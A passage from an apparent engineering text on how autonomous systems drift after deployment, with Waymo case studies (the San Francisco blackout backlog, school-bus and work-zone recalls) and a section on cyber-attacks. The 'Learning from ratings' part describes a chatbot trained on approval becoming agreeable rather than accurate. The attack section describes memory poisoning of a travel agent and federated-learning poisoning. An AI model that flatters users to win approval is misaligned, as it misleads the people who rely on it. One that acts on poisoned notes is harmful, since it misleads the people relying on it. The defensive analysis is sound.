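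DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, took up the wider problem in 2015 with a programme called Building Resource Adaptive Software Systems. It aimed to create software that could work for more than a century while the computers, operating systems and other programs beneath it changed. Researchers in the programme looked for ways to describe what a program needs from its surroundings, so that tools could adapt the program when these changed. Such methods depend on somebody describing the needs correctly. In San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars ran short of human attention. Waymo had set how much of it they would request when the fleet was much smaller.

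### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. In some cases, though, a car sent a remote assistant a request to confirm that it was safe to go, and waited for the answer.

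Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi services, that its cars detected the first dark traffic signals at about noon and had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 5 p.m., the cars began sending far more requests for confirmation than usual, and answers took longer. Some cars waited at junctions for answers, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and worked to park its cars or recall them to depots. It resumed service the next day.

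Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which, by the commission's definition, the car could not proceed without outside help. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and other reports incorrectly described these stops as more than 1,500 separate cars. More than 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself, and a Waymo spokesperson told KQED that staff or tow trucks had retrieved cars 62 times. Waymo pointed out that the total includes stops caused by traffic jams and other drivers, so it overstates the number of cars waiting at dark signals.

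The city's harsher account, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), lists 42 reported incidents with autonomous vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stationary Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, with one call lasting 53 minutes. They spent more than two and a half hours on the line in total, most of it on hold.

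The two accounts also differ on how often first responders moved Waymo's cars. Waymo knew of two cases, whereas the city had records of at least four. More importantly, firefighters on their way to the substation had to move a Waymo car out of their way at about 2:20 p.m., almost three hours before the surge that Waymo describes. A backlog at 5 p.m. cannot explain that obstruction. The city warned, however, that its staff keep records to run emergency services rather than to assess robotaxis, and that it could not cleanly separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut.

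### How the backlog grows

A service that normally answers within seconds can fall minutes behind. In an invented example, 25 assistants each need 30 seconds per request, so together they clear 50 a minute. If 60 requests arrive every minute, the backlog grows by 10 a minute and reaches 300 after half an hour. A car that sends a request then waits six minutes.

| Requests per minute | Cleared per minute | Backlog after 30 minutes | Wait for a new request |
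|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 45 | a few | about 6 seconds |
| 60 | 50 | 300 | 6 minutes |
| 75 | 50 | 750 | 15 minutes |

The 6-second figure comes from a formula that the Danish mathematician Agner Krarup Erlang developed for telephone exchanges. It assumes that requests arrive at random and that the time each one takes varies around an average of 30 seconds. When requests rise by a third, from 45 to 60 a minute, the wait becomes 60 times as long. Waiting times in a normal week would therefore give an operator little warning of how close the service was to its limit.

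Staffing plans for such a service usually rely on cars needing help at different times. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty at any moment for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. That can be enough when cars need help for unrelated reasons, such as a fallen branch or confusing roadworks, but a blackout presents hundreds of cars with the same problem at once. In terms of the guarantee W, S ⊢ R, Waymo's design relied on the assumption that an assistant would answer promptly, which failed when the cars most needed help.

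A backlog also continues after its cause has ended. If requests in the example fell from 60 to 40 a minute, the assistants would need another 30 minutes to clear the 300 cars already waiting. In San Francisco, complaints peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. Requests would have continued after the suspension because the cars still had to get off the streets.

### The critics and the changes

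Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that Waymo's first statements did not explain why its cars had stood still for so long, and that some experts suspected a loss of mobile service. Three days after the blackout, Waymo attributed the delays to the surge in requests. Philip Koopman, an autonomous-vehicle safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the problem appeared to be an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

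In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suggested that poor handling of the queue of requests might have made matters worse, because an operator that ranks and assigns requests badly can cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone would. He labelled this as speculation but pointed to images of robotaxis blocking one another. In such a jam, answering the second car immediately achieves nothing if the first has to wait six minutes. Smith also objected to the waiting itself. Stopping is a common fallback for a car whose software cannot decide what to do, but a human driver would not normally pause in a live traffic lane to wait for advice.

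Missy Cummings, an engineer who once advised the US road safety regulator, argued that blackouts are common enough in California to plan for. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), she called for federal rules requiring backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. At a city hearing in March 2026, the supervisor Bilal Mahmood questioned whether assistants in the Philippines should have to judge conditions in a San Francisco emergency. Waymo's director of product management, Chinmay Jain, replied that their location had made no difference that day. The available evidence gives no reason to doubt this, since an extra signal delay of a tenth of a second each way is trivial compared with a wait of several minutes.

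According to The Voice of San Francisco, Waymo's representatives also told the hearing that they had not suspended the service sooner because they wanted passengers to reach their destinations and because PG&E's forecasts of when the power would return had been too optimistic. The company apologised for its poor communication with the city. However, SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reported that Waymo declined to disclose how long its cars had obstructed traffic or when it would have more staff for emergencies. Outsiders therefore cannot check how much of the disruption came from the backlog.

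The company changed both the demand for help and the supply of it. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals now triggers an internal alert, so that managers can respond earlier. In the invented example, adding five assistants at the start would prevent the backlog, because 30 assistants can clear 60 requests a minute. Adding the same five after half an hour would only stop the backlog from growing, and new requests would still wait five minutes.

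The second change reduces the number of requests. Waymo can now mark a region as having a blackout and notify its cars. A car that then reaches a dark traffic signal does not need to contact an assistant, Jain explained in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026). If the change halved the 60 requests a minute in the example, the original 25 assistants would clear the backlog in 15 minutes.

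The notice also removes a human check. Waymo had introduced the confirmations in its early days "out of an abundance of caution" and concluded after the blackout that they no longer suited a fleet of its size. Its main evidence that the cars can manage is the 7,000 crossings, but Waymo has not said how many of these an assistant had confirmed. The crossings where the software used to request help are probably the harder ones, and the cars now have to make them without help.

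## Changing user needs, new services and software updates

People deliberately change an autonomous system many times over its life, because they want it to work faster, cover more places or suit a particular person. Waymo, for example, removed its cars' requests for confirmation at dark traffic signals. A change that gives people what they wanted can still invalidate the tests used to approve the system.

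### A faster delivery

Changing a setting is the simplest way to meet a new user need. Suppose the shops that use the delivery vehicle ask for quicker deliveries, and its operator raises the speed from 8 to 9 m/s. A journey without stops then takes 11% less time. With the other invented values unchanged, the vehicle travels 2.7 m before it brakes and 10.1 m while it brakes, so its stopping margin falls by more than half, from 4.6 to 2.2 m. At 10 m/s the margin is −0.5 m, and the vehicle would still be moving at 2 m/s when it reached the obstacle.

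The same shops may also want to send heavier parcels. If the extra weight lowers the braking deceleration from 4 to 3.2 m/s², the vehicle can still stop in time at its old speed, but not at the new one.

| Change | Stopping margin |
|---|---|
| None | 4.6 m |
| Speed of 9 m/s | 2.2 m |
| Heavier parcels | 2.6 m |
| Both | −0.4 m |

The combined loss is larger than the sum of the two separate losses, 2.4 and 2.0 m, which would have left 0.2 m. This is because the braking distance is v²/2a, so each extra metre per second adds more distance when the brakes are weaker. An engineer who tested the two settings separately would have approved both.

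### Help for a growing child

Some systems adjust themselves to one person. The mobility device for growing children that Abeywickrama and colleagues describe is one of them. Such a device can share control by blending two commands:

motion = (1 − h) · child's command + h · software's command

Here h is the level of help, from 0 (the child steers alone) to 1 (the software does everything). The right value of h falls as the child learns to steer.

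To choose h, the software needs an estimate of the child's skill. Abeywickrama and colleagues point out that such estimates usually rest on few and noisy measurements, and that the software must work out when to help as well as how. A common method moves the estimate part of the way towards each new measurement:

new estimate = old estimate + g · (measurement − old estimate)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the device scores the child's steering once a week. The child spends a summer practising on a different device, and the true score rises from 40 to 60 while the first device's estimate stays at 40. With g = 0.1, the estimate reaches only 53 after ten weeks of new scores, so the device keeps giving help that the child no longer needs. With g = 0.5, it reaches 55 in two weeks. However, if the child has a bad day and scores 30 when the estimate is 60, the estimate drops to 45 with g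 = 0.5, but only to 57 with g = 0.1. Any g large enough to follow real progress quickly will therefore also react strongly to bad days.

The slow setting instead gives too little help to an elderly person whose abilities are declining. The device also affects its own measurements, because a child who gets a lot of help rarely hits a wall, whether or not they are learning to steer. The child also gets less practice at steering alone.

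After a year, two devices that were identical when they left the factory may respond differently to the same joystick push, and the factory tests no longer describe either one. Engineers can't test every child's version in advance, but they can test limits that should hold for all of them, such as a maximum speed and a minimum distance from stairs at every value of h.

### Learning from ratings

Developers can also train a system on people's reactions, for example by asking users to approve or reject its answers. This training makes the system better at getting approval, which may differ from doing the job well.

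Suppose that a chatbot's users are wrong in 20% of conversations. They approve 80% of answers that agree with them but only 60% of answers that correct them. A chatbot that agrees when the user is right and corrects them when they are wrong gets an approval rate of 76%. One that always agrees gets 80%, although it endorses a mistake in one in five conversations. If the developer trains new versions on approval alone, the chatbot becomes more agreeable and less accurate while its approval rate rises. The developer needs a separate test with questions whose correct answers are known to notice the problem.

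Vehicles can drift in the same way. People who receive parcels may rate the delivery vehicle for speed and undamaged goods, but pedestrians who had to jump out of its way are not asked to rate it.

### Users who stop checking

A system's effect on people can also change because its users rely on it differently. Suppose a robot in a care home picks the wrong box of medicine 1 time in 100, and a nurse checks its choice. If p is the robot's error rate and c is the share of errors that the nurse catches, the share of wrong boxes that reach residents is

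p · (1 − c)

The robot gets 10 boxes in 1,000 wrong. A nurse who is new to it catches 90% of these errors, so 1 wrong box in 1,000 reaches residents. After several months without trouble, the nurse checks less carefully and catches only half, so 5 in 1,000 reach residents even though the robot has not changed.

Improving the robot may not make up for this. If an update halves its error rate and the nurse still catches half of the errors, 2.5 wrong boxes in 1,000 get through, which is more than at the start. A drop from 90% to 80% in the nurse's catch rate is enough to cancel the benefit of halving the robot's errors. Users can also become too distrustful, and ignore a useful warning after too many false alarms. The robot's own logs will not show either change without a record of what the nurse does.

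### The August 2025 release and the school buses

A robotaxi company can send new software to its whole fleet within days, so improvements and mistakes both spread quickly. The best-documented example is a Waymo release dated 20 August 2025, after which some cars that had stopped for school buses moved off too early.

All US states require drivers to stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm, a sign that swings out from the side, is extended. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta approached such a bus from a side street and stopped, but then drove around the front of the bus, near students who were getting off, and continued past the stop arm on the far side. *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes the incident. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, issued this notice in October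 to open an investigation. Because Waymo's fleet was covering about two million miles a week, the agency thought it very likely that similar incidents had happened before.

Waymo gave its explanation in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with NHTSA. Its cars already had a feature to stop them from holding up priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. The August release changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus could calculate that it was in the way of that bus or another priority vehicle. The older feature then moved the car on while the school bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out.

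According to Waymo, the release introduced the behaviour, but the feature that moved the cars was older and had not caused this problem with the previous prediction method. This account is plausible and detailed, but it comes from the company under investigation.

The August release probably doesn't explain every incident. Waymo attributed 12 citations to the behaviour, all for events between 25 September and 14 November. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from the head of NHTSA's defects office to Waymo, mentions 19 violations that the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented by itself. *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2025) reports that Atlanta's schools had six more since May, so some of those may predate the release. Waymo's engineers also found the behaviour while studying an increase in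 such events, which implies that cars had occasionally passed buses before.

The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. On 22 September, Waymo's monitoring picked up the first event that the company later linked to the release. The car involved slowed to 5 mph and drove on, so it may not be the one in Atlanta. Engineers identified the cause in October, and on 30 October the company decided to send a correction outside its normal schedule. All 3,067 affected cars had the correction by 17 November, eight weeks after the first known event. At two million miles a week, the fleet drove about 16 million miles in that time.

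### What regression tests can miss

Developers normally guard against such side effects with regression testing, which means rerunning the old tests after each change to confirm that whatever worked before still works. For a driving system, this can mean running the new software through thousands of recorded or simulated scenes. Waymo's recall report does not describe the tests that the August release passed, so it is not known why they failed to reveal the problem. Good tests can miss a problem of this kind in several ways.

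A test may check the wrong moment. Suppose a simulated car approaches a school bus, and the test ends in a pass once the car stops. Both the old and new software would pass, because the car moves off only several seconds later.

A test may also measure only a component's average performance, which can hide an increase in mistakes where they matter most. In a hypothetical example, a new prediction method makes 300 mistakes in 10,000 scenes where the old one made 400, but in the 50 scenes with stopped school buses it makes 10 mistakes, up from 1.

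Combinations of features are the hardest to test. A system with 30 features has 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three. The prediction method, the feature for priority vehicles and the rule about waiting for the bus together caused the school-bus behaviour, though each could have worked as intended in its own tests. A tester who covered all 4,060 groups would still have to choose a scene for each one that would reveal any problem.

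Comparing the old and new code would not have pointed to the problem either, because it would have shown changes only in the prediction software, not in the feature that moved the cars. Abeywickrama and colleagues make a similar point about specifications. They call for tools that compare the meaning of two versions rather than their text, and that trace the effect of a change through the whole system.

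Many companies also release software to a few vehicles first, which catches common problems but often misses rare ones. The 12 citations came over about seven weeks, or 1.7 a week for the whole fleet. If 5% of the fleet had tried the release for three weeks, the expected number of citations would have been 0.25, and the chance of seeing none would have been about 78%. Internal monitoring can improve the chance of catching a problem by finding events that police do not, but only if it is set up to detect the relevant kind of event.

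### A wrong answer from a remote assistant

Waymo's correction gave staying stopped for a school bus priority over getting out of another vehicle's way. The update also included other improvements to the cars' behaviour around school buses, which the recall report does not specify.

On 20 November, three days after the last car received the update, Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop driving during school bus pick-up and drop-off times. Waymo refused, and Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that the company considered its software fixes sufficient. But in CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025), the district said that Waymo had received a 20th citation by 1 December. By late January, according to Education Week (2026), the district had documented 23 incidents,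 19 in roughly the first three months of the school year and four in the next two, which included the Christmas holidays. Violations in Austin apparently became less frequent after the update but did not stop.

Pickford, a district official, complained to the Texas Tribune (2026) that human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket, but "The Waymos were not learning". A ticket does not change how a robotaxi drives unless engineers update its software. Any such update also reaches thousands of cars that never got a ticket, so a successful correction can do far more than a fine, but an incomplete one leaves the same weakness in every car. In December, Waymo collected data on the district's buses, apparently to help its cars recognise their signals.

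One of the January incidents had a different cause from the one given in the recall. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside stopped for a school bus that was picking up students in Austin. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car asked a remote assistant in Michigan, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Nobody was hurt.

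The car's first action was correct, and the prediction method and the priority feature may have played no part in what followed. During the San Francisco blackout, Waymo's cars had to wait too long for answers, but in Austin the answer came in time and was wrong, and the software acted on it. Almost six weeks before the Austin incident, NHTSA had sent Waymo a letter, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), requesting the criteria by which the software or a remote assistant decides that a car may pass a stopped school bus.

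Five human drivers also passed the bus on 12 January, four of them before the Waymo car did. This gives some support to the company's argument that its cars should be compared with human drivers. Waymo's safety board looked at how often people pass school buses before it decided on the recall. But the comparison doesn't show whether the correction worked. The NTSB is still investigating this incident and the others in Austin, including one on 14 January involving a bus on a special-needs route, and has not yet determined a probable cause.

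### The recall query of November 2026

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 on 2,895 Waymo vehicles to investigate whether a recall's remedy was adequate. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), the agency said most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo reported the correction complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026".

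Both statements can be true. The recalled software was in wide use for about two months, while almost a year passed between the end of the correction and the query. If there had been 15 incidents in those two months and 20 in the following year, most would have come after the correction, yet the monthly rate would have fallen by more than three quarters. To tell whether the rate fell, outsiders need the number of incidents before and after the correction and the number of school buses that the cars met. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post based on the agency's filing, notes that even the total number of incidents is hidden from the public.

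The two sides are also counting different things. A violation leads to a citation only if it is recorded, usually by a camera on the bus, and the police act on it. In its earlier letter, NHTSA asked for every case in which Waymo knew of an allegation, including those where the bus was only starting to extend its stop arm. Waymo's first known event led to no citation.

The absence of citations is still some evidence of improvement. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars received 12 in about seven weeks. Schools were open for at least 15 weeks between the end of March and early November 2026, and the old rate would have produced about 25 citations in that time. Unless the police became much less strict, the cars must have been passing far fewer buses. The record from November to March is worse. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026) explains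 that NHTSA's query is meant to identify the causes of the incidents that followed the remedy. The Austin case suggests that at least one of those causes lies outside the code that Waymo corrected.

### Flooded roads

A system can also encounter new hazards when its operator deploys it in new places, even if the software stays the same. Waymo first offered driverless rides to the public in Phoenix, in the Arizona desert, and later expanded to wetter cities such as Atlanta.

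On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a flooded road with a 40 mph speed limit detected water that might be too deep to drive through, but it only slowed down and drove on, according to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The recall covered 3,791 vehicles with fifth- and sixth-generation software dating back to March 2022, so a recent update is unlikely to be the cause. Waymo does not name the city or blame expansion in the report, but a weakness like this can go unnoticed for years if the cars rarely meet deep water on fast roads.

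Waymo responded on the same day by narrowing the operational design domain, using weather-related restrictions and map changes to keep the cars off fast roads when and where flooding was more likely. These measures took effect much sooner than new software could have, but they did not change how the cars responded to water, and they depended on Waymo predicting where floods would occur. The April restrictions evidently did not keep the cars out of all floodwater. In May, Waymo paused its service in Georgia and Texas because cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026).

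Waymo had refused the same kind of restriction in Austin, where the school district asked it not to operate at certain hours, rather than on certain roads. Waymo said it had already fixed the software in that case, but it had no software fix for the floods.

### Freeway work zones

In November 2025, Waymo began to offer freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* quotes the company's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, as saying that on freeways "the edge cases are different". Pierre Kreitmann, a Waymo engineering director, said that collisions at freeway speeds are more severe and that construction and police activity can differ from those on city streets.

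The stopping formula gives a car with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking of 4 m/s² a stopping distance of about 45 m from 40 mph and about 114 m from 65 mph. At 65 mph, the car therefore has to recognise a row of cones from much further away, where each cone is smaller in the camera image and returns fewer laser points.

Five months after the launch, Waymo's cars began to enter closed work zones. One did so in Phoenix on 11 April 2026, and five more did on 19 April after driving past ramp-closure signs. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved its cars' awareness of planned closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again. A passenger, Elliot Slade, told CBS News that his car sped up in a construction zone that month, with police in the distance.

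Several documents carry the resulting recall's number, 26E035, but they all concern one recall of 3,871 vehicles. Waymo sent its report to NHTSA on 12 June. NHTSA acknowledged the report and assigned the number in a letter of 17 June, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026). Waymo's form, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), has two public versions. The 17 June version lacks a finished remedy, which the 2 July version adds. The form lists 13 entries into work zones and refers to "other events", so 13 is a minimum.

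Waymo said that some cars entered the work zones because they failed to recognise them, and others because they gave too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards. The second reason resembles the school-bus defect, in which a sensible rule about not blocking traffic overrode a more important one about waiting. Such conflicts may be common in work zones, because a car that swerves to avoid one hazard can end up on the wrong side of the cones.

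The update helped cars recognise work zones better, gave those zones higher priority and made cars slow down when they might be inside one. It also gave remote assistants more ways to help a car that had entered a work zone. Waymo began installing the update on 16 June and began to resume freeway driving on 25 June. Every driverless car had the update by 29 June.

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. Waymo said the work-zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions. It also suspended freeway rides in its other markets (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless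 taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

The cause of the November work-zone entries is not yet public. They may reflect a flaw in the June software or a kind of closure it was never designed to recognise. California's regulator cited no work-zone entries in the 19 weeks between the cars' return to freeways and the first November entry. Waymo enlarged its California service area in August, during that period, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides after California DMV says the robotaxis* (2026). The weeks without a cited entry made the software look safer, but the expansion increased the number of unfamiliar closures the cars could encounter.

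## Cyber-attacks and their lasting effects

Attackers also change how autonomous systems behave. Like a scratched lens, an attack can be a fault that causes an error and then a failure. But an attacker can choose when to act and may be able to reach a whole fleet at once, whereas brake pads wear out at different times on different vehicles.

An attack can change the signals a system senses, its software, the data or memory it learns from, or the channel people use to command it. The effects can continue after the attacker stops.

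| What the attack changes | What enters | How behaviour changes | After the attack stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensed signals | noise or false measurements | the system acts on a false picture of its surroundings | it usually recovers, though sometimes slowly |
| Software and updates | altered code | the system does whatever the new code makes it do | the change lasts until somebody installs clean software |
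| Training data or memory | false examples or notes | the system makes wrong choices, perhaps only in certain situations | the change lasts until somebody removes the false material and its effects |
| Command channel | orders from an impostor | the system obeys the wrong person | control ends, but the impostor keeps any data copied |

### False signals

Suppose an attacker makes the delivery vehicle's sensor report an obstacle at 15 m when the true distance is 10 m. The vehicle needs 10.4 m to stop. Its software calculates a margin of 4.6 m, but the true margin is −0.4 m.

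If the vehicle brakes at full strength, it hits the obstacle at about 1.8 m/s. But it may brake more gently because it appears to have room to spare. If it brakes to stop within the whole 15 m, it decelerates at only 2.54 m/s² and hits the obstacle at about 5 m/s (18 km/h). The vehicle's log will also show a distance of 15 m, so an investigator who relies on it will find a normal margin.

Attackers can also mislead a learned detector even when its sensor works properly. Researchers at Lancaster and Cranfield universities studied this in TAS-S, the security project of the UK's Trustworthy Autonomous Systems programme. TAS-S's *Final Report* (2024) describes printed clothing patterns that hide a person from such detectors, even when the fabric stretches or the wearer changes pose. The effect ends when the pattern leaves the camera's view.

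The project also tested UNICAD, a defence designed to detect altered images and clean them up, on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. Under one type of attack, the accuracy of an undefended image classifier fell from 97.6% to 0.8%. With UNICAD, it was 79.3%. However, UNICAD also reduced accuracy on unaltered photographs to 92.9%, which roughly tripled the error rate. A vehicle that is rarely attacked would have this higher error rate on nearly every image.

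### Jamming and spoofing

Satellite navigation systems such as the American GPS depend on very weak radio signals. Jamming drowns these signals in noise, so the receiver can no longer calculate its position. Spoofing sends counterfeit signals that make the receiver calculate a false position. The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, considers spoofing the greater danger because pilots may not notice it.

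GPS losses recorded automatically by aircraft rose from 28.1 per 1,000 flights in 2021 to 56.1 in 2024 and a provisional 57.1 in 2025, according to IATA's *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026). Solar storms and reflected signals can also cause losses, so not all of these came from attacks. IATA identifies military forces as the main source of deliberate interference that disrupts civil aviation.

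Automatic counts of lost signals can miss spoofing, because a spoofed receiver may still produce a position. IATA is developing a separate measure of spoofing. According to Creamer Media's *IATA highlights current significant threats to civil aviation* (2026), airlines' reports of jamming were 67% higher in 2025 than in 2023, and their reports of spoofing were 193% higher. Some of that increase may come from crews reporting more often.

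The effects of interference can continue after an aircraft leaves the affected area. In a sample of about 370,000 flights, IATA found that exposed receivers often took more than 30 minutes to recover. An airliner flying at 800 km/h covers 400 km in 30 minutes.

GPS interference can make a drone lose its position. The US Department of the Interior's safety bulletin *GPS Interference Testing* (2026) warns that it can also disable the drone's obstacle avoidance, its automatic return to base and its geofencing, which keeps it inside a permitted area. The bulletin followed a fatal accident involving a crewed aircraft.

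Shortly after midnight on 14 May 2026, an air ambulance carrying two pilots and two nurses lost GPS over New Mexico during a military jamming test. *GPS jamming active when King Air struck mountain*, from the US Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), gives the timeline from the NTSB's preliminary report. The pilots reported the loss, and at 12:05 a.m. air traffic control asked the military to stop jamming. Normal tracking data returned two minutes later. At 12:08 the crew reported seeing their destination, Ruidoso, and the controller cleared them to approach by sight. At 12:10 the controller told the military it could resume jamming. Five minutes later, the aircraft hit a mountain ridge miles north of a safe route, killing all four people aboard.

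According to the Department of the Interior's bulletin, the jamming may have contributed to the crew's loss of navigation. Investigators have not yet determined the cause of the crash. The night was also moonless, and the airport's automatic weather broadcast was out of service, which ruled out both instrument approaches the crew had requested. Funk (2026), in *Military jamming disrupted a medical plane's GPS system before it crashed*, also notes that pilots had received advance warning of the jamming. Although the jamming was not a hostile attack and no autonomous system was flying the aircraft, the accident is evidence that lost navigation can be dangerous even to trained people with other instruments.

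A drone without GPS can estimate its movement from its accelerometers, but small errors grow quickly. A constant error of 0.01 m/s² shifts the estimated position by 18 m after one minute and by 1.8 km after ten. The TAS-S researchers therefore combined motion sensors with cameras and lidar to produce a second estimate of position. Their software compares this estimate with GPS and stops using GPS when the two disagree. It detected spoofing reliably on KITTI, a public set of recordings from a car. The method cannot detect a false position that lies within the normal error of the second estimate, and the KITTI recordings do not include an attacker who changes tactics.

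### Altered software

An attacker who can replace a robot's software can do far more than one who can only mislead its sensors. The robot may behave normally for months and then misbehave on a day the attacker has chosen. Restarting the robot does not help if the altered program also restarts.

In September 2025, security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published a flaw in four models of walking robot made by the Chinese company Unitree. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) reports that the flaw gave an attacker within Bluetooth range complete control of a robot. An infected robot could also infect others nearby without further action by the attacker. The researchers' published demonstration only restarted the robot, but Makris warned that an attacker could install a hidden program and prevent the owner from installing new software,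 which would also block the manufacturer's repair.

Unitree's record may not be typical. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a survey of four-legged robots, finds large differences between manufacturers and describes Boston Dynamics' Spot as a widely accepted security benchmark.

### Poisoned data and memory

Poisoning means planting false examples in the data a system learns from. Fleets that learn together are vulnerable because one compromised vehicle can affect all the others. In federated learning, for example, each vehicle trains on its own data and sends only the results to a server, which combines them into a shared model.

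Suppose ten delivery vehicles pool their estimates of how hard they can brake on a wet road. Nine send the correct value, 3 m/s², and an attacker makes the tenth send 13 m/s². The average is 4 m/s², so every vehicle calculates a stopping margin of 4.6 m when the true margin is 1.9 m. Repairing the tenth vehicle does not correct the value that the other nine have already received.

The server can easily stop this attack by rejecting the value, because no delivery vehicle brakes at 13 m/s². It could also use the median, which stays at 3, instead of the average. If the attacker sends a plausible value of 4, the average rises only to 3.1. With a neural network, however, each vehicle sends thousands or millions of numbers, and few of them are obviously impossible.

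The Lancaster researchers designed a defence called RAFL for this case. The server first applies fixed rules that compare the statistics of each contribution with those of the others. It also uses a small neural network that learns to compress and rebuild normal contributions, and it treats any that the network rebuilds badly as suspicious. The server then removes the suspicious contributions and combines the rest according to how similar they are. In the project's experiments, which used attacks the researchers had chosen, RAFL produced more accurate models than the other defences it was compared with. A filter for unusual contributions may also discard useful ones, such as those from the only vehicle that has driven in snow.

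Poisoning can be hard to find because it may affect only rare situations. Suppose it makes a detector miss every pedestrian who wears a certain symbol, and 1 pedestrian in 10,000 wears it. The detector's overall miss rate rises by only 0.01 percentage points, too little for a test of average performance to reveal.

Software agents that keep notes between tasks can pick up false information without any training. For example, an agent that books travel may read a web page that falsely says an airline has gone bankrupt, and save the claim in its notes. The agent will then avoid that airline even after the page has disappeared. Checking its code and trained parameters will reveal nothing, because neither has changed. To repair the agent, somebody has to delete the note and find any later notes based on it.

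### Orders from the wrong person

A robot that works as designed can still accept commands from someone who is not its owner. The software engineer Sammy Azdoufal discovered this by accident when he tried to steer his DJI Romo robot vacuum cleaner with a game controller. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* that DJI's servers accepted the credentials for his own robot as proof that he owned nearly 7,000 of them in 24 countries. He could watch their cameras, switch on their microphones and obtain floor plans of strangers' homes. He reported the flaw instead of exploiting it.

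Encryption did not prevent this because it protects messages on their way to the server, and the server was giving the wrong person access. A company can quickly end this kind of control by correcting the permissions on its servers, but it cannot recover a floor plan that somebody has already copied.

### Exposure grows with age

A system can become easier to attack even if its software doesn't change, because researchers and attackers keep finding flaws in old code and the manufacturer eventually stops repairing them. Suppose people find two flaws a year in a robot, and its maker takes three months to repair each one. On average, half a flaw is open at any time. Three years after the maker ends support, six more flaws will have been found and left unrepaired.

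Cryptography also weakens as computers become faster and mathematicians find better ways to break it. Many systems check a digital signature before they install an update, so an attacker who can forge the signature can supply altered software. A sufficiently large quantum computer could break the signature methods most widely used today. A robot built to last 15 years may still be in service when such a computer exists, and its processor may be too weak to run the replacement methods.

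TAS-S explored an alternative for drones that fly in formation. Because the drones move together, each can derive a secret key from its own changes in tilt, which an observer cannot work out from its path. In simulations and flights, the keys matched about 90% of the time. But new defences can become outdated too. The project also tested a rival method, in which two devices derive a key from the radio path between them, and showed that an attacker could use a reflecting surface to recover much of the key.

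Each service connected to a vehicle gives attackers another way in. If, for illustration, each service has an independent 1% chance per year of a serious break-in, a vehicle with three services has about a 3% chance of at least one break-in per year, and a vehicle with 20 services has about an 18% chance.

### The window of exposure

The window of exposure is the time from the discovery of a flaw to its repair across the fleet. By DJI's account, the window for its Romo robot vacuum was about two weeks. DJI's *Security and Continuous Improvement* dates the discovery to late January 2026 and credits an internal review. Vacuum Wars' *DJI Romo Robot Vacuum Security Flaw Exposes Data* reports automatic patches on 8 and 10 February. However, TechRadar's *A simple hack gave the owner of a brand new DJI Romo* reports that DJI had not yet fully fixed the problem.

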